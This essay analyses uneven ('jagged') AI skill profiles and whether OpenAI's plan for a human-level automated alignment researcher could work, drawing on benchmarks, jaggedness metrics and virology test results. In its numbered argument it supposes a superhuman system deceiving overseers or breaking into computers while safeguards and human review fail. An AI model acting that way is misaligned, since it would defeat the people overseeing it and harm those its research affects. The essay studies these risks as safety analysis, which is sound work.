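# Uneven AI skills and the safety of AI research assistants: when the strongest skills pass human level long before the weakest

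## What the argument claims and which plan it was aimed at

Current AI systems are much better than people at some intellectual skills and worse at others. A large language model, a program that learns to produce text from a huge amount of writing, holds more facts than any person could and writes code far faster. The same model may wrongly answer a question that most people find trivial. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, describes how several leading chatbots told a software engineer in Sri Lanka to walk when he asked whether he should walk or drive to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away.

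A system's skill profile is its level on each of a list of skills, compared with people. People have uneven profiles too, but someone who is good at one kind of intellectual work is usually passable at related kinds. An employer can therefore infer a good deal from the description "a competent researcher" when it refers to a person, but much less when it refers to an AI system.

This matters for a proposal, which AI companies have pursued for several years, to have AI systems do research on AI safety. The central problem in that research is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers manage this imperfectly with today's systems, and many researchers expect it to become much harder with superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition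 of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The proposal is to stop partway, at a system about as good as a human researcher, and have it work out how to align the stronger ones.

Critics object that by the time a system matches people at its weakest research skill, it will be far beyond them at its strongest ones, so nobody will ever have a "roughly human-level" researcher to work with.

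### The Superalignment plan

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, committed to the proposal on 5 July 2023. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

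Companies align their current models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad. Leike and Sutskever did not expect people to be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so they planned to first build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align superintelligence in stages. To make sure the first automated researcher was aligned, the team would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model, and deliberately train some misaligned models to check whether its methods caught them.

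Much of this was already in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They believed that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, so human researchers could move from doing the work to reviewing it. They also believed that the plan needed only "narrower" systems with human-level abilities in the domains relevant to alignment research, and that these would be easier to align than general-purpose ones. They listed as a limitation that the least capable models that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous without proper alignment, in which case AI systems would not be much help with the problem.

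The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the company never delivered anything close to the promised share and that its leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The team broke up long before anyone had an automated researcher to try, so none of this shows whether the plan could have worked. OpenAI did not drop the idea. In September 2026 its current chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, listed building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" under the first of the company's three priorities.

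### Doubts about a human-level stage

On 27 July 2023, three weeks after the announcement, Daniel Filan raised the difficulty with Leike in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of Filan's interview podcast AXRP. Filan observed that most AI systems are not exactly human-level at anything. He said the chat models of the day were superhuman in breadth of knowledge, since nobody could know as many facts as GPT-4, but subhuman at arithmetic, at least compared with a person using pen and paper. He asked how much the qualifier "human-level" mattered, and whether it would be a problem for the plan or an advantage if the system turned out to be superhuman at some of the tasks on Leike's list.

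Leike did not dispute the description. A few minutes earlier, he had said that the skill profile of such systems "isn't exactly what a human would do". He took the question to be about risk, and therefore about which skills were superhuman.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a stronger criticism in a long commentary on the announcement. He welcomed the money and the candour about the size of the problem but was deeply sceptical of the plan. He worried that human level is a narrow window, because a system below it is no use as a researcher, nobody knows how to align a system above it, and a developer who overshot might not notice. His more radical worry was that people and machines have such different comparative advantages that there may be no window at all. For example, he expected an automated alignment researcher to become superhuman at detecting problems that resemble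 past ones while staying subhuman at detecting new kinds of problems, which are what a safety researcher most needs to catch.

The idea predates 2023. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies how AI may develop, noted on its page about the term "human-level AI" that mental skills are diverse. If the term means a machine at least as good as a person at each of these skills, the first such machine will be much better than a person at many of them.

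Ben Millwood gave the argument its general form in *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI*, an essay for readers outside the field. AI systems are already faster and cheaper than people on the tasks both can do, and they have broader knowledge. Some problems are easy for AI and others hard, and if progress on each continues at its own rate, systems will have a mixture of superhuman, human-level and subhuman traits. When a system first reaches human level at every skill a given task requires, Millwood expects it to be significantly superhuman at some of those skills already, and still below human level at a fair share of other skills. He concluded that "human-level" is a poor stand-in for the thresholds people worry about, such as the ability to speed up AI research or to seize power, and that it becomes a worse one as systems approach them. A system's lack of some human ability is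 therefore reassuring only if the danger depends on that ability.

Such a profile is now usually called "jagged". *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a September 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues on an experiment with office professionals, used the word for the boundary between tasks that AI does easily and seemingly similar tasks that it cannot do. On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" as his own coinage. His example was a leading model that wrongly answered which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. O'Toole (2026) reports in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the working paper, pointed to it within three minutes, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across it.

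### The argument in numbered steps

None of these writers stated the argument formally, and its parts are easier to judge one at a time. Here, a system's weakest research skill means the skill needed for research on which it compares worst with people, and the crossing point is when that skill reaches human level.

1. Research needs many different skills, and a system can do a researcher's whole job only when it is at human level or better on every one of them.
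2. AI systems stand at very different levels on these skills, compared with people.
3. The skills keep improving, including the weakest.
4. So at the crossing point, when the system can first do the whole job, its strongest skills will be far above human level.

Suppose, for illustration, that the human baseline (the comparison group's level) is zero on every skill, and that a system stands at +4 on recall and −2 on research judgement, meaning the choice of which questions and results are worth pursuing. If judgement improves by one unit a year, it will reach the human baseline, the crossing point, in two years. By then, recall will stand at +6 if it also gains a unit a year, or still at +4 if it does not improve. The lead at the crossing point is today's lead plus whatever the strong skill gains while the weak one catches up.

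The argument therefore depends less on premise 3 than it might seem to. The weakest skill has to improve for there to be a crossing point, but the strong skills only have to not get worse. The premises imply that the system will be at or above human level in every skill and above it in at least one, but not that it will be far above. How far above depends on how wide the spread between skills is today and how long the weakest skill takes to reach human level.

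The spread may be systematic. Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easy-to-measure abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. The mechanism, according to Metz, is that reinforcement learning works well where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming, and less well where that distinction is hard to draw. Research judgement seems to be a skill of the second kind. Still, Metz reports that many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were gone by April 2026.

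Millwood himself raises an objection to the first premise, which is the most open to attack. When a chess program first beat the world's best players, the players very likely still had better intuition, but the program won because it was much better at searching through possible moves. Go programs that could beat the best humans had a glaring weakness that mid-level players later learned to exploit. Similarly, an AI system may do good research without good research judgement by trying every promising direction at once and filtering the results. If so, it becomes useful before the crossing point, when its lead on its strongest skills is somewhat smaller than the argument predicts and its worst skills are still below human level. The system is no closer to human level across the board, so substituting one skill for another changes when the trouble starts, but its skills are still uneven.

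### Two conclusions

People draw two conclusions from step 4 and often treat them as one. The first is that no system will ever be human-level in every skill. The second is that it would be unsafe to use such a system as an alignment researcher.

The first claim follows almost directly if "human-level" means equal to people skill by skill, but a different definition avoids it. AI Impacts considered reading the term as "competitive with a human", which would allow a machine some superhuman talents and some gaps. It found this reading hard to pin down, because a microscope might count as superhuman if the test is what a company will pay. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that if intelligence could be measured on a single scale, anything that rose from below people to above them would have to pass through an overall human level, with its own pattern of strengths and deficits. They deny that there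 is such a scale. Any overall score requires weights for the different skills, and another equally plausible set of weights would give a very different result. A defender of OpenAI's plan can still say that "roughly human-level" meant roughly as productive as a human researcher. That is a coherent target, but it leaves open which skills will be far above human level when the system reaches it.

Since Leike had accepted the uneven profile from the start, the first conclusion was no refutation of his plan. The damage has to come from the second, which needs premises that steps 1 to 4 do not contain:

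5. The skills far above human level include some that can do serious harm, such as deceiving overseers or breaking into computers.
6. The system would use those skills in ways its developers did not intend.
7. The safeguards around the system, and people's checks on its work, would fail to prevent the harm.

Each of these can be false while steps 1 to 4 are true. Premise 5 would be false if the system were superhuman only at recall and translation. Premise 6 is a claim about alignment, and it is where the plan is most open to the objection that it is circular, because OpenAI would have to align the automated researcher before it could trust its work on alignment. Filan raised a version of this objection when he asked Leike what problems would be left for the system to solve.

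The second conclusion can also be true without the first. The caveat in OpenAI's 2022 text concerns the least capable models that can help at all, and it doesn't require any skill to be superhuman. Filan relayed a similar criticism, that a useful alignment researcher has to be creative, plan towards a goal through steps that are not obvious, and think well about how AI systems go wrong, and that this combination may be dangerous in itself. This criticism is about the skills the job requires, while the argument from uneven skills is about the extra skills that come with them. Anyone deciding whether to use a system has to check for both dangers. Pachocki, who still favours building an automated researcher, makes the general point, without mentioning a human-level stage, that an AI does not have to match all human capabilities to be very useful or very dangerous, and that "it just needs to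 surpass enough of them".

### Assistant or replacement

How much of the argument applies depends on what people ask the system to do. Leike described two quite different arrangements to Filan and expected one to develop into the other.

In the first, the system is an assistant with bounded tasks. A researcher asks it to read a finished paper and suggest the next experiments, to write the code for an experiment, or to look at the results and report what it finds. Leike thought that a system that did these tasks superbly would be very valuable and wouldn't need long-run goals, because it would only have to do well over the next few thousand tokens, the short chunks of text that a model produces one after another. A person reads each result before anything further happens.

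The second arrangement is a handover, in which AI systems run the research and people no longer check each step. Leike wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because the tasks left to people limit how fast the research can go. If AI work takes almost no time and people still do a tenth of the tasks, they can get through about ten times as much research as before. If they do a hundredth, the factor is about a hundred, and if they do a thousandth, about a thousand. This gives any organisation in a hurry a reason to hand over the last few tasks as well. Leike said that with perhaps millions of "virtual human equivalents" at work, people could not look at all of it and would miss important bugs. He still wanted some people to stay in the loop and follow at a high level what the systems were doing.

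Filan saw a tension between the two pictures, because deciding what to do next is one of Leike's small tasks, yet doing it well seems to require a view of the whole project. Leike answered that the system's instructions could include the broader goal, and that people could train it by judging whether a suggested direction looked good, without waiting years to see how the project turned out. A chain of small tasks would then replace a large one. He accepted leaving some of the system's ability unused because an automated researcher, unlike a commercial chatbot, does not have to beat a competitor's product.

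Premise 1 holds for a handover, where the system needs every skill that research needs. It holds much less for an assistant, because people keep the tasks that call for its weakest skills and so do not have to wait for the crossing point. Premise 7 is also easier to resist when a person inspects each result and can tell a good one from a bad one. Using the system only as an assistant hardly affects premise 5. A model that only writes code for one experiment has the same superhuman skills as a model that runs the whole programme, and a bounded task limits what people ask of those skills without removing them.

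## Listing the skills research needs and choosing a human baseline

To find a system's weakest research skill, someone has to list the skills that research needs and decide which people to compare the system with. A different list can change which skill is weakest, and comparing the system with different people can shift by years the date when a skill passes human level.

### What AI researchers do

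For the research organisation Epoch AI, Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work (*Automation of AI R&D*, 2024). Their descriptions fell into six areas: studying other work, creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, and communication. Researchers do not go through these in order. For example, someone coding a test of a new idea might get an unexpected result, form a hypothesis about the cause, and test it with a smaller experiment before returning to the original one.

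Owen's areas become seven skills if we list changing course separately. Researchers change course at every stage, so a list of stages tends to leave it out.

| Skill | What it involves | What Owen's interviewees expected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the literature | Finding and understanding earlier work | Seven of the eight mentioned it, without a forecast |
| Choosing a question | Research direction, new ideas | Harder to automate |
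| Designing experiments | Turning an idea into a concrete plan, setting priorities | Unclear, as they disagreed on how formulaic it is |
| Coding and running experiments | Writing code, debugging, organising and watching training runs | Mostly easier to automate |
| Reading results | Deciding whether results confirm a hypothesis and why a system behaved as it did | Harder to automate |
| Changing course | Revising or dropping a plan in the light of results | No separate forecast |
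| Writing up | Papers and documentation | No forecast, and often an afterthought |

Choosing a question and changing course make up most of research judgement. Six of the eight people stressed that early planning decisions are vital to a project, although they take little dedicated time. Everyone described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming, and one said that debugging, broadly defined, took about 70% of their coding time. Coding would therefore top a list weighted by hours, but the choice of question would replace it if the list were weighted by consequences.

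All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation tasks such as coding and debugging. The two most optimistic predicted that within five years AI agents would write code and run experiments from descriptions in ordinary language, which happened in about two. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), research staff at leading AI companies now delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, and some delegate all their coding.

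The order the interviewees expected has held up better than their timing. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an open model for mathematics and search, nine core contributors rated AI's autonomy in 11 kinds of development work on a scale from 1 to 5. They put deployment engineering and running and monitoring experiments at level 4, designing model architectures and learning algorithms at level 2, and the other seven at level 3. These ratings are one team's opinions of its own tools. They measure how much the team leaves to AI, which is related to skill but doesn't compare AI with people.

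An entry that looks like a single skill may be several. Owen's interviewees placed debugging among the easier tasks, but three of them pointed out that an explicit error message is easier to deal with than code that runs but gives wrong results. GPT-6, two generations newer than the models they were using, still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Choosing a question can also be split into coming up with ideas and picking the better one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which roughly follows Owen's list, cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

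The measured gap between the strongest and weakest skills depends on how finely the list divides the work. If an entry's score is the average of its parts, splitting the entry can lower the list's lowest score or raise its highest, but it can't bring them closer together. A critic who lists fifty skills will therefore tend to find a later crossing point and a wider gap than a defender who lists seven, even for the same system. The argument's first premise limits this splitting because it covers only skills that research cannot do without. Anyone who adds an entry should be able to say what research would fail without it.

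### Lists of abilities and lists of tasks

Owen's list describes work. The alternative is to list mental abilities from psychology, such as memory, reasoning and attention. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind proposal for measuring how jagged a model is.

Cognitive lists have a manageable ten to twenty main headings, which psychologists derived in a principled way. Practical lists are easier for users to interpret and fit existing benchmarks better, but they are either enormous or somewhat arbitrary. Morris and colleagues mention two standard inventories, one with 232 work activities and the other with about 14,000 skills. They also considered lists based on what people use AI for. These lists by definition lag behind what the systems can do, so they don't much help someone decide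 whether to start using a system.

Morris and colleagues worried that evaluators who use lists of cognitive abilities may look only for human-like ones and overlook skills that people don't have. They also thought it was hard to tell whether a system that passes cognitive tests will do well at real work, because researchers have not yet validated the tests for AI models.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a newer paper also from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) proposed ten cognitive faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. They left out creativity because it is hard to isolate and score objectively, and speed because it depends partly on hardware. They still wanted evaluators to measure speed,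 and they considered tests on the real workflow essential before deployment. A profile over these ten faculties could miss both ends of an AI system's range of research skills, since speed is probably among its strongest and originality may be among its weakest.

Practical lists of skills miss abilities that people take for granted. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, observed that employers look for what distinguishes one applicant from another and assume that all applicants share the same basic mental abilities. That assumption is reasonable for adults but unsafe for AI. When the researchers asked employees which abilities their work required, relatively few chose metacognition, plausibly because people find it hard to notice themselves doing it. Owen's interviews probably have the same gap, since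 they also relied on people describing their own work.

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked several leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, to build a web app for practising simple chess endgames. The models could write the hundreds of lines of code for a board with draggable pieces, but they often filled it with illegal positions. Claude Code, a coding agent, kept the same approach after several failures, although the chess library it had already imported could have checked the positions. Mineault and colleagues expected that newer models might well manage this task. On a practical list, the agent would get a good mark for coding, but no entry would record its failure to try something else. Mineault and colleagues call this a failure of metacognition and cognitive flexibility, and they found that the test suites AI companies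 publish with new models substantially under-represent such abilities. A researcher would call it not changing course, which is a good reason to keep that entry on the list even though no interviewee named it.

### The standard score and the jaggedness index

Results on different tests need a common scale before anyone can compare them. Morris and colleagues use the standard score. Take the model's result x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's results spread:

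z = (x − μ) / σ

A score of 0 is the human average, and a score of +1 is one standard deviation above it. Scores are then limited to between −C and +C, with a suggested C of 3, so any score above +3 becomes +3 and any score below −3 becomes −3. Without a limit, one vastly superhuman result could outweigh all the others, and the formula would divide by zero on a task that no person can do.

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's own limited scores z′ over N tasks, where m is their mean:

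J = √( (1/N) × Σ (z′ − m)² )

It is 0 when the model is equally far from the human average on every task, whether above or below, and it can't exceed C.

The worked example uses two models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a competition exam for strong secondary-school mathematicians in the United States, with 15 one-point questions. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

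| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's result | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Maths (AIME 2025) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Maths (AIME 2025) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

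Gemini 2.5 Pro's maths score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99. With only two scores, the index is half the distance between them. That is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or 1.50, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and (2.29 − 0.47) / 2, or 0.91, for Gemini 3 Pro. The index fell because the newer model gained about 1.5 on visual reasoning and only 0.3 on maths.

Morris and colleagues offered this as an illustration of the method and did not endorse the two benchmarks. Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, and neither is one of the seven research skills. Both tests also have a maximum score. Full marks in maths, 15, is a standard score of 2.50, and full marks on the puzzles is 1.57. A model with full marks on both would therefore have an index of 0.47, however uneven its underlying abilities were. Much of the drop from 1.50 to 0.91 may come from the newer model approaching the maximum maths score, so the drop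 is weak evidence that profiles are evening out.

The limit of 3 is a bigger problem for assessing the argument from uneven skills. If human scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 740 is 3 standard deviations or more above the average. A system as good as that person gets the same score as one that far outperforms everyone who has ever lived. If a system at the crossing point has research judgement at 0 and recall at +6, the limit cuts recall to +3 and the index is 1.5. With recall at +60, the index is still 1.5. The argument is about how far above people the strongest skills will be at that point, and the limit hides any lead beyond 3 standard deviations.

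Morris and colleagues acknowledged that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggested tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance, which correspond to 2.3 and 3.1. That makes the limit easier to interpret but hides just as much of the performance above it. Burnell and colleagues have a similar problem because they place a system by the percentage of the human sample it outperforms, which can't exceed 100%. Both choices are sensible for describing a model to users or measuring progress towards matching people, but neither can measure differences above its limit, which are the ones that matter for this argument.

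*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of eight AI research tasks, is built so that models far better than the human experts still get meaningful scores. For reading or writing speed, a plain rate such as pages per hour is probably clearer than any standard score.

### Which people to compare with

Morris and colleagues describe two obvious baselines, a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts, but their example mixes them, calling the maths baseline expert and the visual one human. Suppose instead that average adults took the maths paper and scored a mean of 1 point, with a standard deviation of 1. These figures are invented, but most adults would struggle with the paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro would then stand at +12.2 in maths and Gemini 3 Pro at +13.25. From the older model to the newer one, the index would fall from 2.01 to 1.26 with the limit of 3, and from 6.61 to 6.39 without it. The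 profile would therefore look much smoother with the limit and almost unchanged without it.

Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as the human baseline. That is reasonable for testing whether a system has people's general abilities. It doesn't work for research, because most adults have never designed a machine-learning experiment and would do it badly. A system could be far better than them at choosing research questions and still be no use to a laboratory.

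The crossing point also depends on the baseline. In the earlier example, a system is at −2 on research judgement and +4 on recall, and gains one unit a year on both. Suppose the baseline there is typical experts, who are two units better than average adults at judgement and one unit better at recall.

- Compared with average adults, the system is at 0 on judgement today. The crossing point has arrived, and recall is at +5.
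- Compared with typical experts, the crossing point comes in two years, when recall is at +6.
- Compared with the best researchers in the field, who might be two units better than typical experts at judgement and no better at recall, it comes in four years, when recall is at +8.

Depending on the baseline, the system is either already at human level on every skill or four years away. In this example, the stricter baseline also gives recall a larger lead, because recall improves during the extra years by more than the stricter baseline takes off its lead. That would not hold if recall had stopped improving. The example uses units of the same size for every group, but standard scores may not. If experts' results vary less than the general public's, the same lead over the average is more standard deviations when measured against experts.

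For an assistant, the natural baseline is whoever would otherwise do the task, and that can differ from skill to skill. Owen found that senior advisers tended to do the high-level planning and their juniors the detailed planning. A laboratory could compare a system with a junior researcher on coding and with a senior one on choosing questions. In a handover, no senior researcher checks each step, so the system needs to match a senior researcher on judgement too.

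The comparison should also include the tools that the AI system and the human researcher each use. For simplicity, Morris and colleagues compare a model on its own with people working unaided. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and the model's results without tools would not predict how the system performs in use. They accept the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it.

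### When one strength covers for a weakness

When testers let a system use all its tools, one ability can stand in for another without their noticing. The best-known attempt to prevent this is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human intelligence. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and testers can use any good test of the tasks listed under each ability.

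| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
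| Total | 27% | 57% |

The GPT-5 column is a year old, and developers have released stronger models since. It still shows how a list can hide a strength. GPT-5 gets only 3% for speed, which looks like one of its weaker areas. It earned full marks for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, and nothing for the other seven parts, which include reaction times and moving a mouse pointer. Chatbots can write a page of text in seconds, far faster than a person, but full marks for writing speed are worth only 1%.

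Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a strength makes up for a deep weakness. Current models cannot store new memories for the long term, so users paste entire codebases into the model's context window, the text it can attend to at one time. This is expensive, and they expect it to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. Similarly, search tools hide a model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile of scores because the total can also mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

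How much this matters depends on what someone needs from the system. Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system accomplishes and ignore how it does so. If a search tool always finds the right paper, a researcher has little reason to care whether the model remembered it. The workaround becomes a problem when it fails on a task that looks similar to those where it worked. A research project that runs for months is a likely place for this failure, since the assistant has to remember in March why the team dropped an idea in January.

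Good writing can hide weak experimental design. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), AI systems tried to reproduce the decisions people made in existing research. Given the idea, they designed experiments that scored 0.36 on average for agreement with the human ones. Given the findings, they wrote papers that scored 0.65. Agreement with people is an imperfect measure of quality, because a different design could be just as good. But a supervisor who reads only the finished paper sees the system's stronger skill, writing, and has to infer the weaker one, design. *TasteVal* avoids this problem by having the model under test only propose experiments and interpret the results, while the same coding agent implements and runs the experiments for every model.

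### Matching a profile to a job

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues tried to match AI systems' ability profiles to the requirements of actual jobs. They started with 18 mental abilities and had two AI models rate how much each question in a collection of existing benchmarks required each ability. They dropped two abilities on which the raters didn't agree and merged those that tended to occur together, which left eight. They then inferred each system's level on these eight from which of about 19,500 questions it answered correctly.

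All six systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI, had similar strengths and weaknesses. On average, they were strongest in semantic memory (knowledge of facts), followed by social cognition and language. They were weakest in planning actions, reasoning about how to use things to get a result, and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of view). These three skills were also the hardest to separate statistically, so their order is uncertain. The two strongest systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, were well ahead of the other four in integrating and controlling information, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was also far ahead of every other system in planning. The six differed much less in factual knowledge.

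To measure job requirements, Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees to pick the five most important activities in their work and divide 100 points among the abilities each activity needed. They combined the two sets of numbers with a formula in which one parameter, p, sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Suppose a task needs two abilities equally, and a system scores 16 on one and 1 on the other. At p = 1, the combined score is the ordinary average, 8.5. At p = 0, which they used by default, it is the geometric mean, 4. As p falls towards minus infinity, the combined score approaches the weaker ability's score, 1.

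The parameter p represents much of the disagreement over whether a system needs human-level skills across the board before it can do research. The premise that a researcher's job needs every skill at human level corresponds to the extreme where only the weakest ability counts. Millwood's chess example, in which fast search made up for poorer intuition, corresponds to a higher value. Prunty and colleagues let the user choose p and did not estimate it from how people or systems perform at work. They found that Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in first place for 17 of the 18 activities over a wide range of values. That helps an employer choose between systems, but whether the best one is good enough at a job can still depend heavily on p.

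The study has other limits for judging research assistants. The employees came from fields such as logistics, sales, administration and programming. The tests were mostly text, and the systems ran without the tools and external memory they would have in a laboratory. No question demanded the highest level of any ability, so the tests provide little evidence about the top of the range. Prunty and colleagues also haven't yet given the same tests to people, so their profiles can show that a system is better at recalling facts than at planning, but not whether its planning is above or below human level.

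## Measuring the strongest skills: recall, breadth and speed

People who make the argument from uneven skills usually cite recall, breadth of knowledge and coding speed as the skills in which AI systems are already far beyond people. But "beyond people" can mean different things, and a test that shows one is poor evidence for the others.

- A system can be faster. It does work that a competent person could do, but in much less time or in many copies at once.
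- A system can be wider. It covers more fields than any one person, without knowing any of them better than that field's specialists do.
- A system can be better. It does work that the best expert could not do, however much time the expert had.

A system can surpass people in speed, as a photocopier does, in breadth, as an encyclopaedia does, or in quality, as a chess program does when it plays better moves than the world champion. A laboratory with enough money could match a faster system by hiring more people and a broader one by hiring the right mix of specialists, but hiring would not help it match a system whose work is better than any expert's. A supervisor who doubts a broad system's answer can likewise ask a specialist, but has nobody to ask about work beyond the best expert's ability.

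### Recall compared with expert virologists

To calculate a standard score, testers need to know how widely people's results vary, but few knowledge tests come with that information. The Virology Capabilities Test is an exception. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, built it from 322 questions, some with images, on practical laboratory work with viruses, such as why an experiment went wrong. Expert virologists also answered questions from the test, and a model's percentile is the share of those experts it outscored.

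If the experts' results are assumed to follow a bell curve, a percentile can be converted into a standard score, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the experts' average. The 50th percentile becomes 0, and the 84th becomes about +1, because about 84% of experts score below the point one standard deviation above the average. The experts here are virologists, so 0 means a typical virologist, not a typical adult.

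A reader posted the results of six successive leading models in a comment on Greenblatt's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), an essay on what further scaling would add once AI systems match top humans.

| Model | Accuracy | Percentile among expert virologists | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8% | 43rd | −0.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.4% | 61st | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.9% | 69th | 0.50 |
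| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 33.6% | 75th | 0.67 |
| o1 | 35.4% | 89th | 1.23 |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94th | 1.55 |

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, only about one expert in 17 outscored it on these questions. The standard scores are less precise than they look, because they depend on how a limited group of people happened to do. Between the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points and the standard score by 0.56. Between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, accuracy rose by 8.6 points but the standard score by only 0.46.

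In April 2026, a year after o3, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filters for biological content switched off. It scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test, which put it in the 100th percentile, the highest possible. Among the leading models SecureBio had tested, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before.

The 100th percentile has no standard score, because a bell curve never quite reaches 100%. Beating every expert in a group is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If 30 experts took a test, a model with a standard score of +2 would have about an even chance of beating all of them.

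Accuracy can be used to get around this, roughly. In the table, each extra percentage point of accuracy corresponds to about 0.065 standard deviations. If that rate held for higher scores, 52% would correspond to about +2.1 standard deviations and full marks to about +5. GPT-5.6 Sol, the next model in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, scored about 54%, or +2.2. These figures are guesses because they extrapolate beyond the best expert in the sample. They suggest that the models lead specialists on the specialists' own subjects by a couple of standard deviations, which is a large lead but much smaller than "knows more than anyone" implies.

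Virology scores from different sources are hard to compare because they can cover different questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the 172 questions that need images, out of 279 in its version of the test. Experts scored 21.1% on the remaining text questions. Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, but its score counts only the questions it answered, and it refused more than 90% of the test. Experts also often answer only some of the questions, so a person's score can depend on very few answers. On another SecureBio test, the one expert whom GPT-5.5 did not beat had answered two questions.

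These figures come from SecureBio, an outside tester, rather than from the developers. But SecureBio depends on developers for early access to their models, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supported the development of the virology test.

### Breadth across fields

SecureBio has three more knowledge tests. One covers the methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and another covers work on especially dangerous human pathogens. The third, World-Class Bio, has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than every human expert on each of the four tests.

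The most striking result is on World-Class Bio, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%. Experts score under 15%, according to Ben Mueller of SecureBio in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*. Much of that gap probably comes from the model's breadth, because a person who knows one of the benchmark's rare subjects has little reason to know the others. The low human score doesn't mean that the model knows each subject better than the few people who work on it.

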